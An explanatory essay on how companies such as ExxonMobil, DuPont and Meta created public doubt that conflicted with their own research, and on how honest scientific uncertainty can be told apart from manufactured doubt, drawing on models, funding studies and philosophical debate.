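The internal documents expressed more uncertainty in their wording than in their numbers. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, quote a 1979 Exxon study which reported that, according to the most widely held theory, current fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". The same study warned of great uncertainty in the existing models. Black had also stressed the models' shortcomings before showing his results. The 2023 paper says that company scientists did not particularly emphasise uncertainty, which fits the error bars better than these memos.

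Exxon circulated a 1982 briefing widely among its managers but restricted it to company use. The briefing's best estimate was that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It mentioned that the Antarctic ice sheet might melt and flood Florida and Washington, and said that preventing the warming would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion. But it also said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, and concluded that changing energy use "amid all the scientific uncertainties" would be premature because of the severe impact on the world's economies.

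This briefing presents the argument that more research was needed before acting to readers inside the company. Some people at Exxon evidently believed it, and in 1982 it was a respectable position. The briefing does not show that the company privately thought immediate action was necessary.

Exxon's researchers published their climate science in journals, and a 1982 memo described their results as "in accord with the scientific consensus". Supran and Oreskes say that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it, unlike the asbestos companies that left tumours out of the Saranac report. The internal papers matter because they show that Exxon had understood and accepted the published science.

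### Advertisements on the opinion page

Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, bought space on the opinion page of *The New York Times* for advertorials, paid pieces that looked like editorials. Supran and Oreskes compared 36 of these with 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers and 47 other publications. They judged whether each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by people.

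Among the documents that took a position on human-caused warming, 83 per cent of the papers and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged it. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials acknowledged it, and 81 per cent of them expressed doubt. A typical paper from the company had perhaps tens or hundreds of readers, while the advertorials reached millions.

In calculating the 80 per cent figure, Supran and Oreskes did not count doubts against the company if they were reasonable at the time. They excused doubts expressed up to 1990 about whether the planet was warming, and doubts expressed up to 1995 about whether humans were the cause, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body, reached those conclusions in those years. Nearly all the internal documents date from before 1990, when both allowances applied. Without the allowances, 61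 per cent of the documents that took a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, 17 per cent only acknowledged it and 22 per cent only doubted it. The allowances are sensible, since a scientist in 1982 was right to have doubts. The 80 per cent figure therefore shows that the private doubts were reasonable for their date, even though they were common.

The public doubts were harder to excuse because they came later. A 1988 internal Exxon memo recommended that the company publicly "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Most of the advertorials expressing doubt appeared from 1997 onwards, after the IPCC had found a human influence on the climate. One from 2000, headed "Unsettled Science", used a reconstruction of Sargasso Sea temperatures. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this use "very misleading" because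 one patch of the Atlantic cannot represent the whole planet.

The internal findings in the table all come from Exxon and the public statements all from the merged company, so the table does not include Mobil's earlier advertising.

| Subject | What Exxon's scientists reported | What ExxonMobil said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of climate models | 1982: doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming | 1999: projections rest on "completely unproven" models or "sheer speculation" |
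| A coming ice age | 1977: carbon dioxide would produce a "super-interglacial", an unusually hot period | 2001: "people were concerned about global cooling" in the 1970s |
| When human-caused warming would become detectable | 1979 to 1985: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limit judgements about the human role |
| 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 450 | 1982: 1.3°C of extra warming | 2015: "We do not really know" the effects |

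The ice-age statement is literally true, since some scientists did expect cooling, but only about 14 per cent of the peer-reviewed literature from 1965 to 1977 predicted it, and Exxon's own scientists agreed with the majority. The claim about detection contradicts the company's own research most clearly. Its scientists had predicted roughly when human influence on the climate would become detectable, and the IPCC announced that it had been detected at about that time, but ExxonMobil kept saying that nobody could tell whether humans were having an effect.

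### ExxonMobil's objections

In an undated reply to Inside Climate News, which published many of the memos in 2015, ExxonMobil called them "cherry-picked" and pointed to its history of climate research. It accepted that greenhouse gases were warming the planet but said "additional research is required" to understand the effects on the climate. In 2023 a spokesman, Todd Spitler, said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign, according to Michigan Public's *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt* (2023).

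Spitler's first point is correct, and Supran and Oreskes agree with it, but it makes the advertorials harder to defend. If Exxon's understanding kept pace with everyone else's, the company knew by 2000 that the IPCC had found a human influence on the climate.

ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes the accusations as a coordinated campaign by activists, with money from Rockefeller family charities. One of these charities did help fund the 2017 study. The company also quotes a 2015 post in which Naomi Oreskes asked whether Exxon had deliberately misled the public and answered, "Of course they did!" Oreskes and Geoffrey Supran have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. This background is relevant, but it does not make the study's counts wrong, just as R. A. Fisher's work for tobacco manufacturers did not refute his argument about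 heredity.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, made a more specific critique, which Inside Climate News summarises in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He objected that Greenpeace had selected the advertorials, which were a tiny fraction of those the company had run. He said that the study had blamed Exxon for statements by Mobil, a separate company until 1999. He also cited a review, commissioned by ExxonMobil, that questioned how the study classified documents.

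*Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) examined a larger set of 1,448 advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with climate change. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether people were warming the planet, 72 per cent expressed doubt, compared with 81 per cent in the smaller Greenpeace collection. The Greenpeace collection had made the company look somewhat worse, but the conclusion did not change. Across all years, 51 per cent of the advertorials that took a position expressed doubt, and 38 per cent acknowledged human-caused warming. Of the 15 from 2005 onwards that acknowledged it, 14 did so only by implication, for instance by discussing ways to cut emissions.

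Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered the criticism of their method in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* by saying that ExxonMobil had hired the reviewer, Kimberly Neuendorf, to help defend it against lawsuits, and that no journal had published her report. That is a reason to read her review sceptically, but it does not address her criticisms. One of the two researchers had classified all the documents in the 2017 study. When both independently classified a sample of 36, they agreed on the overall position 89 per cent of the time. They may still have shared a bias if they expected the same answer, but it would have to be very large to explain the result. Even if ten of the 21 advertorials they classified as doubting human-caused warming had really acknowledged it, the share of advertorials acknowledging it would rise only to half.

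The most serious objection is that, before the merger, the internal research came almost entirely from Exxon and the advertorials from Mobil. Supran and Oreskes reply that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both companies. That may be legally right, but it does not show that whoever wrote Mobil's advertisements in 1997 knew what Exxon's scientists had found.

Mobil's own records provide much of this missing evidence. In a 1983 status report, Mobil described a possible warming of 3 to 6°F from doubled carbon dioxide and warned that governments might restrict fossil fuels. In 1995 it helped write a primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobbying group. According to the primer, contrarian theories "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account of greenhouse warming. Two years later Mobil told readers in an advertorial that nobody knew "what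 role man-made greenhouse gases might play". Exxon also expressed doubt before the merger. In a 1996 pamphlet, it called the idea that fossil fuels affect the climate at all an "unproven theory".

### What the courts have decided

ExxonMobil often cites its court victory in New York in December 2019. The state's attorney general had accused it of misleading investors, and Justice Barry Ostrager rejected the claims after a twelve-day trial. Justin Anderson, one of the company's lawyers, sent the judgment to a federal appeals court with a letter saying that it exonerated ExxonMobil on every claim. Those claims were narrow, covering what the company told investors between 2013 and 2016 about how its business plans allowed for future climate regulation (judgment enclosed in Anderson, 2020). The attorney general had to prove that a false statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor,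 and failed.

Ostrager did not rule on whether ExxonMobil had misled the public about climate science. He wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he did not intend to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. But he found the complaint hyperbolic, and the company can fairly say that the state failed to prove one prominent accusation of deceit.

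ExxonMobil won another investor case in 2026, before a Texas jury. A pension fund had accused the company of misstating the costs of climate change, among other things, according to *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026), by the company's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. In 2023 the judge refused to let the climate claims proceed as a class action because the alleged misstatements had not affected the share price. The class claims that went to trial concerned an oil sands project and gas fields.

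In a different kind of case, cities, counties and states accuse oil companies of deceiving the public about climate change and want them to help pay for the damage. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 in one of these suits, brought by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, against Exxon Mobil and the Canadian company Suncor Energy. The companies wanted the court to block the suit because, they argued, federal law bars state-law claims over worldwide emissions. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. After the argument, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was uncertain.

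A win for Boulder in *Suncor v. Boulder* would allow its claims to continue towards a trial, where more documents may come out, but a ruling for either side would not establish whether the companies had lied. Lawyers in some of the cases want papers that New York's attorney general collected but never made public. Matthews and Eaton, who saw some of these papers, reported in *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change* (2023) that Exxon scientists supported research questioning mainstream findings even after the company had said it would stop funding groups that denied climate change.

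### How to prove a gap

Anyone who accuses a company of contradicting what it knew has to prove that the finding existed when the company spoke. A dated document can prove this only if it contains a result or a considered judgement. One employee's speculation does not count as corporate knowledge, since somebody in a large company will have worried about almost everything.

Showing that a firm lied also requires evidence that the finding reached the people who made or approved its public statements. A spokesman who never saw the laboratory's report may be wrong without lying, though the company may still be at fault for not telling him. Black spoke to the Management Committee, and managers throughout Exxon received the 1982 briefing. Neither document shows what Raymond had read by 2000. But by then the company's leading climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had contributed to the IPCC's 1995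 chapter on human influence on climate, and the company later listed that chapter among its publications.

Finally, the public statement must contradict the finding, so both must concern the same question. Raymond's statement that the science did not justify drastic measures fails this test because it is a judgement about policy, and the 1982 briefing had made much the same judgement in private. But his report also said science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. This is a factual claim, and it contradicts the chapter Kheshgi had worked on. Critics who quote the two sentences together weaken their case, because only the second conflicts with what the company knew.

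A company can meet the test without hiding its research, because it can contradict its own published papers if its customers do not read them. Proof of a gap between what a company knew and what it said also does not settle whether a government should have restricted the product, since a company may lie about a small risk.

### DuPont and PFOA

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that resist heat, water and grease and break down very slowly. From the 1950s, DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of withholding information it should have reported. According to the agency, the company had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and had found it in local drinking water in the 1980s. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

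DuPont's own staff had made these findings, but they are harder to use against a public statement because they concern exposure. Finding a chemical in a baby's blood does not show that it makes anyone ill, so a company could know about the exposure and still say truthfully that it had no proof of disease. But the law required companies to report evidence of a substantial risk, and failing to do so was an offence. The EPA therefore did not need to show that DuPont's public statements contradicted what it knew, or argue about what an advertisement implied.

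Companies that defend themselves by calling for more research rarely agree in advance to accept the results, but DuPont did in a 2004 settlement of the residents' lawsuit. It agreed not to dispute, in the residents' cases, that PFOA could cause any disease that a panel of three independent epidemiologists linked to it. The panel studied the exposed communities, where about 69,000 people had given medical information. By 2012, more than half a century after the plant began using PFOA, the panel had found probable links between the chemical and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million.

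### Meta's research on its users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, constantly studies its users. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal slides that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A 2019 slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In March 2021 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that research showed using social apps to connect with others could benefit mental health.

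Meta replied that the figure described girls who already had body image problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 difficulties in the survey, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It also pointed out that the research recorded what teenagers believed about the app. Without a comparison group, their answers cannot show that Instagram caused the harm. Zuckerberg's claim was more selective than flatly contradictory, because it was true of some uses but left out the unfavourable result.

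Stronger evidence appears in a court filing from lawsuits by American school districts, made public in November 2025. According to the filing, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and the company then ended the project. The plaintiffs contrast this with Meta's later statement to Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta says the study was flawed because people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. This objection is reasonable, since participants know whether they are using Facebook, but a company that wanted to know the answer could have run a better study.

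## How can honest studies produce a false public doubt?

Tobacco and oil companies made public statements that their own files contradicted, but a company can also mislead people while citing only genuine studies. Studies of the same question give different results by chance, so someone who chooses which results the public hears about can create doubt that the evidence as a whole does not support. This is one form of manufactured doubt, which is doubt that someone creates or enlarges beyond what their own evidence supports in order to delay action.

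### Passing on only the convenient results

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner built a computer model of this tactic in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). In the model, scientists choose between two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is better, but the scientists know only that it is either somewhat better or somewhat worse. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B test it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A and learn nothing about B. They share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and all of them revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

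The model also contains policymakers, who run no tests, start out sceptical of B and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policymakers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists. Even so, in many simulations the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

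The arithmetic is easy to follow in an example. Suppose a new treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and the old one for 50 per cent. A health minister thinks the new treatment's success rate is either 60 or 40 per cent, and puts the odds on 60 at 1 to 3. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A whole study therefore multiplies them by

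1.5^(successes − failures)

Now 100 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients. The average study has six successes and four failures, but by chance about 17 of the 100 will have fewer than five successes. Together, those 17 studies have about 47 more failures than successes.

The minister hears directly from ten of the scientists. Their results are typical and together contain 20 more successes than failures. The maker of the old treatment then sends her the 17 bad results. She has now seen 27 more failures than successes, and her odds on the new treatment fall to about 1 to 170,000. If she had seen all 100 studies and nothing else, she would have counted 200 more successes than failures.

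She may have counted some results twice, because a few of the 17 could come from scientists she had already heard from. Removing the repeats leaves her with about 22 more failures than successes, so she is still badly misled. Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulations with and without the repeats and found the same pattern, though the propagandist had less effect without them.

Suppose the scientists had instead put the same 1,000 patients into ten studies of 100. Only about 2 in 100 studies of that size would show fewer than 50 successes, so the maker of the old treatment would have nothing to send about 84 per cent of the time. If the minister again heard from one scientist in ten, a typical result would raise her odds to about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the new treatment.

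More research may not settle the question. Another 100 small studies would give the company about 17 more misleading results to send, and the minister would become even more confident in the wrong answer. In the model, a long scientific debate helps the propagandist whenever the filtered results outweigh what policymakers hear directly from scientists. Adding more scientists often helps the propagandist too, if policymakers keep listening to the same number.

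A company can also pay for its own studies and publish only the ones it likes. With money for 1,000 patients, its best plan in the model is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and report only the 400 or so in which the new treatment fails. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new treatment. Real journals would not print such tiny studies, but a company still gains by making its studies as small as journals will accept. Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results often works better than producing one's own, especially when many scientists are running small studies. Sharing is also cheaper, and nobody can dismiss the results as company science.

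Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, US rules required broadcasters to balance their coverage of controversial topics, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. In the model, a journalist who reports one result for each side never leaves policymakers better informed than one who picks two results at random, and often leaves them much worse informed. With the ten-patient studies above, a balanced pair averages about one more success than failure, compared with four more for a random pair, so the minister would still move towards the truth, but about a quarter as fast.

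### How far to trust the model

Weatherall and colleagues are too generous in describing their policymakers as updating rationally on all the evidence they have, because the policymakers treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. The minister is misled because she does not know how many studies there were. Suppose she knew that there had been 100 and that the company had sent her every bad one. If the new treatment worked only 40 per cent of the time, about 63 of the 100 would have had fewer than five successes, so learning that there were only 17 should convince her that the treatment works.

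The model also leaves out political donations, advertising and people's wish to keep believing what suits them. This was partly deliberate, since the aim was to see whether selective sharing alone could mislead people. It can, but the model cannot show how much of the delay over tobacco was due to selective sharing. Weatherall and colleagues think their results, combined with the historical record, give strong reasons to believe it was an important cause.

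One of their own findings weakens that conclusion. The larger the difference between the two options, the fewer misleading results there are to share. Smoking raises the rate of lung cancer so much that researchers would rarely have missed the link by chance. Selective sharing was probably more useful to the companies in the later dispute over passive smoking, which raises the risk much less.

### Paying researchers whose methods already suit the company

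The scientists discussed so far have all used equally good methods. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, consider what happens when methods differ and a company can choose whom to fund. Their example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats and that doctors widely prescribed to prevent heart attacks.

In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could also threaten patients' lives. His group tested them by counting deaths, which takes years. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, had drug company funding and measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which takes days or weeks. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.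 Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and chaired an industry conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. His measure gradually became the standard one, even among researchers with no company money.

In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that revealed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field without corrupting anyone in it.

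In their model, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment, and the drug is worse. Each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method is biased enough in the drug's favor. Now and then a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns the method of someone already in the field, most likely someone who runs many trials.

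If five of the 20 use a flattering method and everyone runs 75 trials a round, the five produce 25 per cent of the evidence. If the company pays each of them for another 100 trials, their share rises to 44 per cent, and so does the chance that the next newcomer will learn a flattering method. In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, although the money never affected what anyone believed or which option they chose to test.

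The model probably exaggerates how long such a bias would last, because the researchers in it never change their methods or compare them with anyone else's. Real cardiologists eventually checked the heartbeat measure against deaths, though by then many patients had died.

Larger studies would not have solved this problem. A trial of a million patients that measured only heartbeats would have shown very precisely that the drugs made heartbeats more regular.

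### Accurate research on other causes

A company can also fund good research on other causes of a harm linked to its product. Coca-Cola has paid for and publicised studies of how exercise affects weight. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) explains how such studies can mislead people even when they are accurate. If someone is sneezing, a cold or a high pollen count could explain it, and learning that the pollen count is high makes a cold less likely. In the same way, people who know that obesity is rising and then learn that inactivity contributes to it may reasonably put less of the blame on sugary drinks.

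People who had blamed only sugar are right to change their minds if inactivity causes much of the problem. But they reach the wrong conclusion when they hear far more about one cause than the other. Direct evidence on how much weight people gain from sugary drinks would correct the mistake, because it doesn't depend on how strong the other causes are.

Rival industries sometimes use this tactic against each other. In the mid-20th century the sugar industry funded research linking dietary fat to heart disease, while groups such as the British Egg Marketing Board funded research linking heart disease to sugar. Tobacco companies supported Wilhelm Hueper's research on asbestos and lung cancer. His work was sound, and it gave the companies another cause of lung cancer to point to.

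### Measuring the effect of funding

The best-known measurement comes from Barnes and Bero's *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), which covered 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those 39 were written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After adjustment for each review's quality, topic, date and whether it was peer-reviewed, the odds of finding no harm were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties. The estimate is very imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 477), but even a 16-fold difference would be large.

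Barnes and Bero could not tell whether money changed the authors' conclusions or the companies picked authors who already agreed with them. The second process, called industrial selection, would produce the same pattern without changing anyone's mind.

A newer review of research on meat and health has the same difficulty. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) classified the conclusions of 500 studies. Of the 78 with declared ties to the meat industry, 69 per cent were favourable to meat, compared with 9 per cent of the 323 without ties. Studies with ties were therefore about eight times as likely to be favourable. The paper gives the figure as 16 times, but that is a ratio of odds, adjusted for study design and quality. Differences in quality did not explain the gap, so a reader who checked only whether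 a study was well done would have missed it.

The strongest evidence that funding affects published results comes from trials of psychiatric drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. On average, the drugs studied looked 49 per cent more effective when their own manufacturers were involved in the trial. The difference cannot be due to companies testing better drugs or choosing weaker rivals, because the trials being compared tested the same drugs.

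Most of the difference seems to come from results that companies did not publish. The doses, trial lengths and patient types that Oostrom could observe explained almost none of it. If there were four trials for every one in the data, and the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials that Oostrom found, including them would remove about 90 per cent of the effect. That figure is rough, because nobody has seen the missing trials. But it suggests that drug companies, like the propagandist in the model, run ordinary trials and publish the ones that turn out well.

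According to *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble*, a large review of drug and device studies found that those with manufacturer funding more often reported favourable results. Funding does not always have a visible effect, however. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* looked only at hand surgery and found no relationship, across 178 trials, between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

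Company support for social media research goes mostly to a small group of scientists, as expected under the selection model. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. Of these, 49 per cent had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20 per cent disclosed a tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration.

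Industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern could draw attention away from the product and toward its users. But companies may also pick these researchers because they are good, or because answering their questions requires company data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot show that funding caused the difference.

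### Lists of tactics

Other researchers have catalogued what companies do. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science, together with scientists associated with it. They identified 28 tactics, five of which all the groups used:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
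- recruiting reputable supporters
- misrepresenting data, which includes citing only the convenient results
- using exaggerated or absolute language, such as "junk science"
- influencing government

Four of the five groups also blamed other causes.

The list shows what to look for and suggests that selective sharing is common. Goldberg and Vandenberg also call the five shared tactics the most effective, but their evidence cannot show this because they did not measure whether any tactic changed what people believed. They studied only groups already known for spreading doubt, with no honest organisations for comparison. A company defending a harmless product might also criticise weak studies and recruit well-known scientists, and Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that some of the tactics have legitimate uses.

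### Which remedies would help

The minister's main problem was not knowing how many studies there were. Researchers can solve this by registering each study publicly before it begins, so that anyone can see which results are missing. Leading medical journals began to require this for clinical trials in 2005. Oostrom found that the advantage of company-funded trials shrank afterwards, and was smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Some of the improvement may be due to other changes, including a 2007 US law requiring researchers to report their results.

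Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing. They also suggest that policymakers consult as many scientists as possible. In the example above, the minister would have needed to hear directly from about 24 of the 100 scientists to outweigh the company's 17 results.

These measures work against selective sharing but do little about industrial selection, where the bias lies in the method. Disclosure helps readers know when to be careful, but it doesn't change which methods get the most money. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, public funding made matters worse when the agency gave grants to the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. Public funding helped when the agency ignored company-funded work in awarding grants. Many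 scientists would object to that rule, since it gives them no credit for good research that a company paid for.

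## How can honest uncertainty be told from manufactured doubt?

Registering studies and disclosing funding make research easier to judge, but people still have to decide whether to believe a company that calls the science unsettled. In the 1950s R. A. Fisher and the cigarette companies both said that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer, Fisher because he had a real scientific objection and the companies because they wanted to keep selling cigarettes.

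### Four conditions for harmful dissent

Motive is a poor test of whether doubt is honest, as Biddle and Leuschner (2015) explain in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*. Their example is the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes regulation, which they say offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. Paying for a conclusion seems wrong, but scientists often set out to get a particular result, and the wish for money or fame can help science by spreading researchers over more lines of work. Someone who cared only about money would be a poor guide, but outsiders can rarely prove that a person has no other motive. Some people who deny human-caused climate change also sincerely believe what they say.

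Biddle and Leuschner therefore look at the research and at who bears the risk of error. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis, such as "this chemical is harmful", is likely to impede knowledge if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates an established standard of its field.
3. The research avoids errors that would hurt producers, at the price of more errors that would hurt the public.
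4. The two kinds of error fall largely on different people.

Bisphenol A is a chemical whose toxicity is linked to its similarity to the hormone oestrogen. Of the government-funded studies of low doses, 90 per cent found a link with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen. Every study has to trade false positives against false negatives, so leaning one way is not in itself bias. But toxicologists had an explicit standard that test animals should respond to the kind of substance being tested, and the studies using this strain violated it.

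The choice of rat greatly affects how much can be learned from a study that finds no harm. Suppose harm and no harm seem equally likely beforehand. If a study would detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of harm to 17 per cent. If insensitive rats cut the detection rate to 10 per cent, finding nothing lowers it only to 49 per cent, but the company can still cite the study as negative.

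Bad research can slow science down when a powerful industry stands to lose from the findings it attacks. Physicists would ignore a shoddy attack on Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, because the claim threatens no such industry. Climate scientists, however, had to deal with their critics. In 2005, after two critics attacked a graph of past temperatures by Michael Mann and his colleagues, Congressman Joe Barton demanded Mann's computer code, funding sources and research history. Mann said that answering took a great deal of time and required legal advice.

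### What the critics say

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think such criteria cannot distinguish honest uncertainty from manufactured doubt. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they called targeting dissent as an obstacle to public policy "both misguided and dangerous", and they developed the argument in a 2018 book, *The Fight Against Doubt*.

They first object that the criteria miss some inappropriate dissent. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, summarises their counterexamples. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, threaten drug companies' profits, so their dissent does not meet the third condition. This does not refute Biddle and Leuschner, who offered sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, but it makes their list less useful. The second condition can also be hard to apply. Biddle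 and Leuschner say that Mann's critics discarded a real warming pattern as noise, but the two sides disagreed partly about whether it was noise.

Excluding people with money at stake would not work either. In a review of *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman repeats two of the book's examples: Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former head of the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy.

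Criteria like these can also discourage useful dissent. The public health researcher Michael Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, but publicly criticised anti-smoking groups for making inaccurate claims about secondhand smoke. He says in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that other campaigners then accused him of taking tobacco money, and that he was expelled from a leading email list on tobacco policy.

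Finally, arguing over who is a legitimate dissenter can distract from the policy dispute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared an emergency contraceptive safe and effective for females of all ages, yet girls under 17 still needed a prescription until the courts intervened. That was a disagreement about values, and Furman points out that more evidence does not resolve such disagreements.

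De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather repair public trust in science than target dissent. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to dissenters, a decision that led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. Had he trusted the mainstream, the dissenters would hardly have mattered. But building trust takes years, as Elliott notes in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, and officials and journalists often have to decide now. Nash (2018), in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving bad dissent alone can be dangerous too.

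Others have tried to repair the criteria. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, proposes treating the four conditions as matters of degree and weighing them together. Miller proposes three conditions, any one of which makes dissent inappropriate. Two of them concern whether the process was politically legitimate and whether the risks of error fall fairly. These are good questions for a government, but a claim can be true even if acting on it would put unfair risks on people.

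Miller's third condition, that a standard of evidence must not rule out one answer in advance, is more useful for judging honesty. In 2001 an industry researcher fed ladybugs corn engineered to kill rootworms, and almost all the ladybugs were dead after eight days. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and judged the corn safe.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann make a strong case against using any of these lists to decide who may take part in a scientific debate. Deciding how far to rely on a company's statement is easier, because trusting an honest speaker too little is a smaller mistake than silencing one, provided that people still look at the evidence.

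### Six questions about the speaker

Six questions help show whether a speaker is exaggerating the doubt, though an honest speaker may do badly on one or two.

Someone who honestly doesn't know whether a product is harmful can usually name a result that would change their mind. A company that wants delay has a reason not to name one, because a study might then find it. Probability theory also requires that if a reassuring result would lower an estimate of harm, an alarming result would raise it. Suppose a company puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent, expects its next study to be reassuring three times out of four, and says a reassuring result would lower its estimate to 15 per cent. Then an alarming result must raise the estimate to 75 per cent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average 30. A company that lowers its estimate after every reassuring study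 but dismisses every alarming one breaks this rule.

A company that honestly reports many tests of a product should publish some findings that hurt it, because even a harmless product will produce some by chance. If a company runs 60 independent tests of a harmless product, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it should expect three false alarms, and the chance of getting none is less than 5 per cent. A long record with no bad results therefore suggests that the company left some out, or that its tests were unlikely to find harm even if it existed.

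The most direct test of whether a company exaggerates its doubts is to compare its public statements with its private ones, though this requires dated internal documents like those researchers found in Exxon's files. The comparison can also clear a company if its managers express the same doubts to each other as to the public.

A company may keep demanding more proof. This can be reasonable, since a new objection may expose a real weakness in the earlier studies. Fisher's objection did, and he stated it precisely enough for Jerome Cornfield's group to answer it. The warning sign is a speaker who stays just as doubtful after critics have answered an objection, and moves on to another.

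Companies also make claims about benefits and safety. If ten years of experience is too little to show that a product causes disease, it is also too little to show that it doesn't. Weaker evidence can be enough for a claim that would do little damage if it were wrong, but a false claim of safety can do a great deal of damage.

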